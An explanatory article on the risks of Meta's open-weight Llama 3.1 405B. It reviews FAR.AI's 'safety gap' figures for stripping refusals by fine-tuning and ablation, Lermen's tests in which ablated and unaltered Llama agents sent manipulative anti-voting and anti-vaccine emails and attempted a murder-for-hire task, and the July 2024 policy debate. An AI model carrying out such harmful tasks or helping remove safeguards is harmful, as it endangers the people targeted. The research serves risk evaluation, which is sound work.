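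Meta did not report whether these models refused requests. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that, to their knowledge, Meta had evaluated such weapons risks without first removing its models' safeguards. If they are right, some teams may have lost time to refusals, and the result applies to Meta's own model rather than the altered copies. If Meta used unrestricted models, the result is considerably more reassuring.

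### FAR.AI's safety gap

Dombrowski and her co-authors at FAR.AI tried to measure what safety training was holding back. They combined two tests into a number they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also checked which of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, so they could record an answer even from a model that would have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers, according to an automatic judge. The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability after someone removes the safeguards.

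For biology, the original 405B had an accuracy of 85% and answered 3% of the dangerous questions:

0.85 × 0.03 = 0.0255

FAR.AI then trained it on a few dozen examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Its accuracy stayed at 85%, and it now answered 80% of the dangerous questions:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

The gap is about 0.65 (0.68 − 0.0255). Nearly all of the change comes from compliance, as expected if safety training suppresses answers without deleting knowledge.

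The same calculation for the other models, using the accuracy and compliance figures of Dombrowski and colleagues, gives this table for biology:

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | Gap | After ablation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
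| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | – | – |

In the table, effective dangerous capability after refusals are removed rises with model size, because larger models know more. FAR.AI's headline finding is that the gap between the original and refusal-free versions also widens with size, but in the table it widens less regularly, since it also depends on how strict the original was. Llama 3.1 70B already answered 39% of the dangerous biology questions, so removing its refusals changed less than it did for the 8B, whose ablated version has the widest gap in the table. FAR.AI left Llama 3.1 70B out of its charts because its results overlapped with those of Llama 3.3 70B, but the results for the two originals differ by a factor of two.

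A model that answered every question by guessing among the four options would score about 0.25, so the 1B model's 0.33 after fine-tuning isn't evidence of much ability. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous open-ended questions as on harmless multiple-choice ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. They know of no public test that pairs realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could help an attacker.

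The safety gap also does not measure uplift, because the study did not compare the model's answers with what a search engine would find. A score of 0.68 means that the altered 405B usually answered and usually had the relevant knowledge. Meta's experiments tested whether such a model would help a person. The two sets of results are compatible, since a model can contain a lot of knowledge about biology and still add little for someone who has the internet and six hours.

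FAR.AI's figures are relevant to the weapons experiment, however. If Meta used the ordinary 405B, its participants had a model that refused 97% of FAR.AI's openly dangerous biology questions. They could have rephrased their requests, and planning questions are often less blatant than those in FAR.AI's test, but refusals that frequent could easily hide an advantage the model would give without them.

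Removing refusals degraded small models more than large ones. FAR.AI had an automatic judge rate answers to 100 trivia questions. Fine-tuning on harmful examples cut the 8B's rating from 93% to 70%, but the 405B's only from 97% to 92%. Ablation lowered the 8B's rating only to 92%. FAR.AI did not manage to make a good ablated version of the 405B. It did fine-tune the model on one server with eight processors after compressing the weights, so a small research group could alter Meta's largest instruct model.

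Some safeguards also disappeared when nobody was trying to remove them. FAR.AI trained the 405B on 50 examples of safe answers, taken from a collection in which many answers are refusals. The model then answered 60% of the dangerous biology questions. A business that customises Llama for harmless work could therefore end up with a much more compliant model without knowing it, and publish it without labelling it "uncensored".

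### Llama as an agent

Simon Lermen, who had helped to undo Llama 2's safety training in 2023, tested whether Llama 3 would carry out harmful tasks as well as talk about them. He turned the 8B and 70B instruct models into agents, programs in which a model repeatedly chooses a step, uses a tool to take it and reads the result. The tools included web search, a browser, an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet. He also built agents from copies whose refusals he had removed by directional ablation, and gave all the agents 20 harmless tasks and 15 harmful ones.

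The 70B model was competent at tasks that needed only a few steps, and the 8B did reasonably well too. With its refusals removed, the 70B attempted very serious tasks, including persuading and paying someone to kill another person. But the unaltered 70B also carried out many harmful tasks. It looked up a person online and sent them a personalised email urging them not to vote, and in another task it wrote to someone to argue against getting vaccinated.

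Much of this behaviour therefore did not depend on removing the model's refusals. In Volkov's tests the original 70B had answered about a fifth of harmful requests, and Lermen's results suggest that it refused even less often when using tools. One likely reason is that Meta trained it to refuse mostly in conversations, where a harmful request looks different from a list of tasks for an assistant with an email account. Removing the refusals adds less danger if the original model already does many of the same things.

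Lermen's results also show why removing refusals from the weights is more useful to an attacker than using a jailbreak prompt. He had earlier used such a prompt to build an agent from Command R+, Cohere's open-weight model. That agent struggled with harmless tasks, and when he asked for a polite email, it wrote a hostile one. The ablated Llama had no jailbreak prompt to interfere with ordinary tasks.

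A reader argued that nobody needed to edit the instruct models to get an agent without refusals, because Meta had also published the base models. Lermen replied that base models are hard to steer, and that Meta had trained only the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 to use tools. So refusals in the instruct model matter more for agents than for chat. Anyone can build an uncensored chatbot from the base model, as the Dolphin team did, but would have to repeat the tool training to get a comparable agent.

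The tests were small, and Lermen designed and graded them alone. He counted every run without a final answer as a refusal, so an agent that got stuck was scored the same as one that declined. He warned that agents could game his grading. When a reader doubted that the agent could pursue a long-term goal such as making money, Lermen agreed that it could not keep going for hours, partly because Llama 3 could take in so little text at a time. The agent's emails went to Lermen or to mailboxes he had set up, so the tests do not show how strangers would have reacted.

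### The argument in July 2024

People knew from the start that users might remove the 405B's refusals, but they disagreed about whether this mattered. On the day of the release, Semafor's *Meta releases its most powerful AI yet* (2024) noted that users could modify the model to remove its guardrails.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers, thought releasing model weights was dangerous. CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024) quotes his remarks to *Wired*, in which he predicted that "cyber criminals everywhere will be delighted" and said that people fine-tune models for their own purposes, some of them very bad. He also rejected the comparison with open-source software, where many people can read the code and find its flaws, because nobody can read a model's weights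 that way.

In a letter quoted by Platformer, Mark Zuckerberg argued that models learn from information already on the internet, and that the test should be whether a model can cause more harm than information people can quickly find with a search engine. Meta designed its two experiments around that comparison. Zuckerberg also argued that if AI is widely available, larger institutions can keep smaller bad actors in check.

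Hinton was right about what people would do. The first altered copy of Llama 3.1 8B appeared the day after the release, and later surveys found some malicious applications built on uncensored models. Meta's results partly support Zuckerberg on the question of harm, at least for the tasks Meta tested. The two men were partly arguing about different things, because criminals can use a model without becoming much more capable.

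Comparing a model with a search engine also leaves out the work a model can do. A fraudster could already find advice on writing a convincing message, but would still have to write a separate one for each victim. Lermen's agent did both the research and the writing. Meta's Wan and colleagues accepted that Llama 3 could help to scale up moderately convincing phishing, but argued that this added little risk because other models could do the same. That was a good argument in July 2024, but if developers justify each new release by comparing it with earlier ones, the total risk can grow without any single release appearing to cause it.

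The US government sided with open weights for the time being. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report on them on 30 July 2024, a week after the 405B came out. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor for emerging risks but not restrict the weights of "currently available systems". *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the agency considered marginal risk, meaning the risk specific to open weights rather than to AI in general. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

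The press release, *NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation* (2024), advised against "immediately restricting" the largest models and called for new government capabilities to monitor them, which is a narrower conclusion than a finding that open models are safe. NTIA had begun collecting comments in February, so its report can't have had much to do with the 405B in particular. The recommendation was reasonable given evidence as thin as Meta's, provided that somebody did the monitoring. If monitoring later showed a serious risk, the government could restrict only future releases.

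Casey Newton of Platformer took a similar view. He found Zuckerberg's argument sound enough for models that could do little more than repeat their training data, but less convincing for future models that could reason and carry out complex plans.

### How long the question stayed live

The 405B fell from second place to 169th on Epoch AI's index because other models overtook it. Its score is 128, and the best score is now 173.

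The size of the drop depends on the ability being tested.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Best score Epoch lists |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge | 85% | 88% |
| Graduate-level science | 51% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 50% | 98% |
| Hacking challenges | 8% | 93% |

Llama 3.1 405B still scores close to the best models on academic knowledge, partly because the test leaves little room for improvement. FAR.AI's accuracy measure is also a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so a refusal-free 405B is probably about as well informed by that measure as it was in 2024. It is far behind the best models at solving hard problems and at hacking.

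The 405B stayed relevant to people who wanted a model without refusals for longer than its overall rank suggests, because many of the models ranked above it are closed and outsiders cannot edit their weights. The better comparison is with the best open model that somebody has already altered, which for most people was the edited Llama 3.3 70B by December 2024. Whether the 405B's release added risk therefore mattered most for a few months, when few people could run the model and nobody is known to have removed the refusals from Meta's instruct version.

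Meta's experiments became outdated just as quickly. Meta found no clear advantage from using a model that solves 8% of Epoch's hacking challenges, but that result cannot be applied to an open model that solves most of them. A developer releasing such a model would have to run the experiments again with the refusals removed.
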